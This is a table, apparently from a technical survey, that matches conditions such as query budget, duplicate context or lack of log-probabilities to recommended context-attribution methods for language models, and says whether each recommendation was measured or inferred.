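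| Conditions | Preferred approach | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering with about 40 sentences, 20 to 60 queries, and a choice between CAMAB and KernelSHAP | CAMAB | Measured on HotpotQA, with both models at 40 queries and LLaMA alone at 20 and 60 |
| The same task with 100 queries | KernelSHAP for the largest drop from removing three or five sentences | Measured with one model, but the lead is small and BERTScore favours CAMAB |
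| At least as many queries as sentences, and only the most influential sentence matters | Leave-one-out | Inferred from the definition of the score |
| Accurate scores for all sentences, with somewhat more queries than sentences | Balanced design with complements and a linear fit | Inferred from the variance formulas |
| Many queries can run at once and waiting time matters | Random or balanced subsets | Inferred from the timing of single queries |
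| The context probably contains duplicates | Random or balanced subsets, not leave-one-out | Measured for random subsets on PDF reports with copied facts, inferred for balanced ones |
| Joint effects matter and hundreds or thousands of queries are affordable | ProxySPEX | Measured against the lasso and SPEX |
| Leave-one-out scores for a large model that has a smaller relative | AttriBoT | Measured on three question-answering benchmarks |
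| Leave-one-out scores for thousands of segments, with access to the weights | Sketching | Inferred from the theorem, with a test on only 12 chunks |
| No log-probabilities, and support for the answer matters more than influence on the model | MaxShapley | Measured against human labels |
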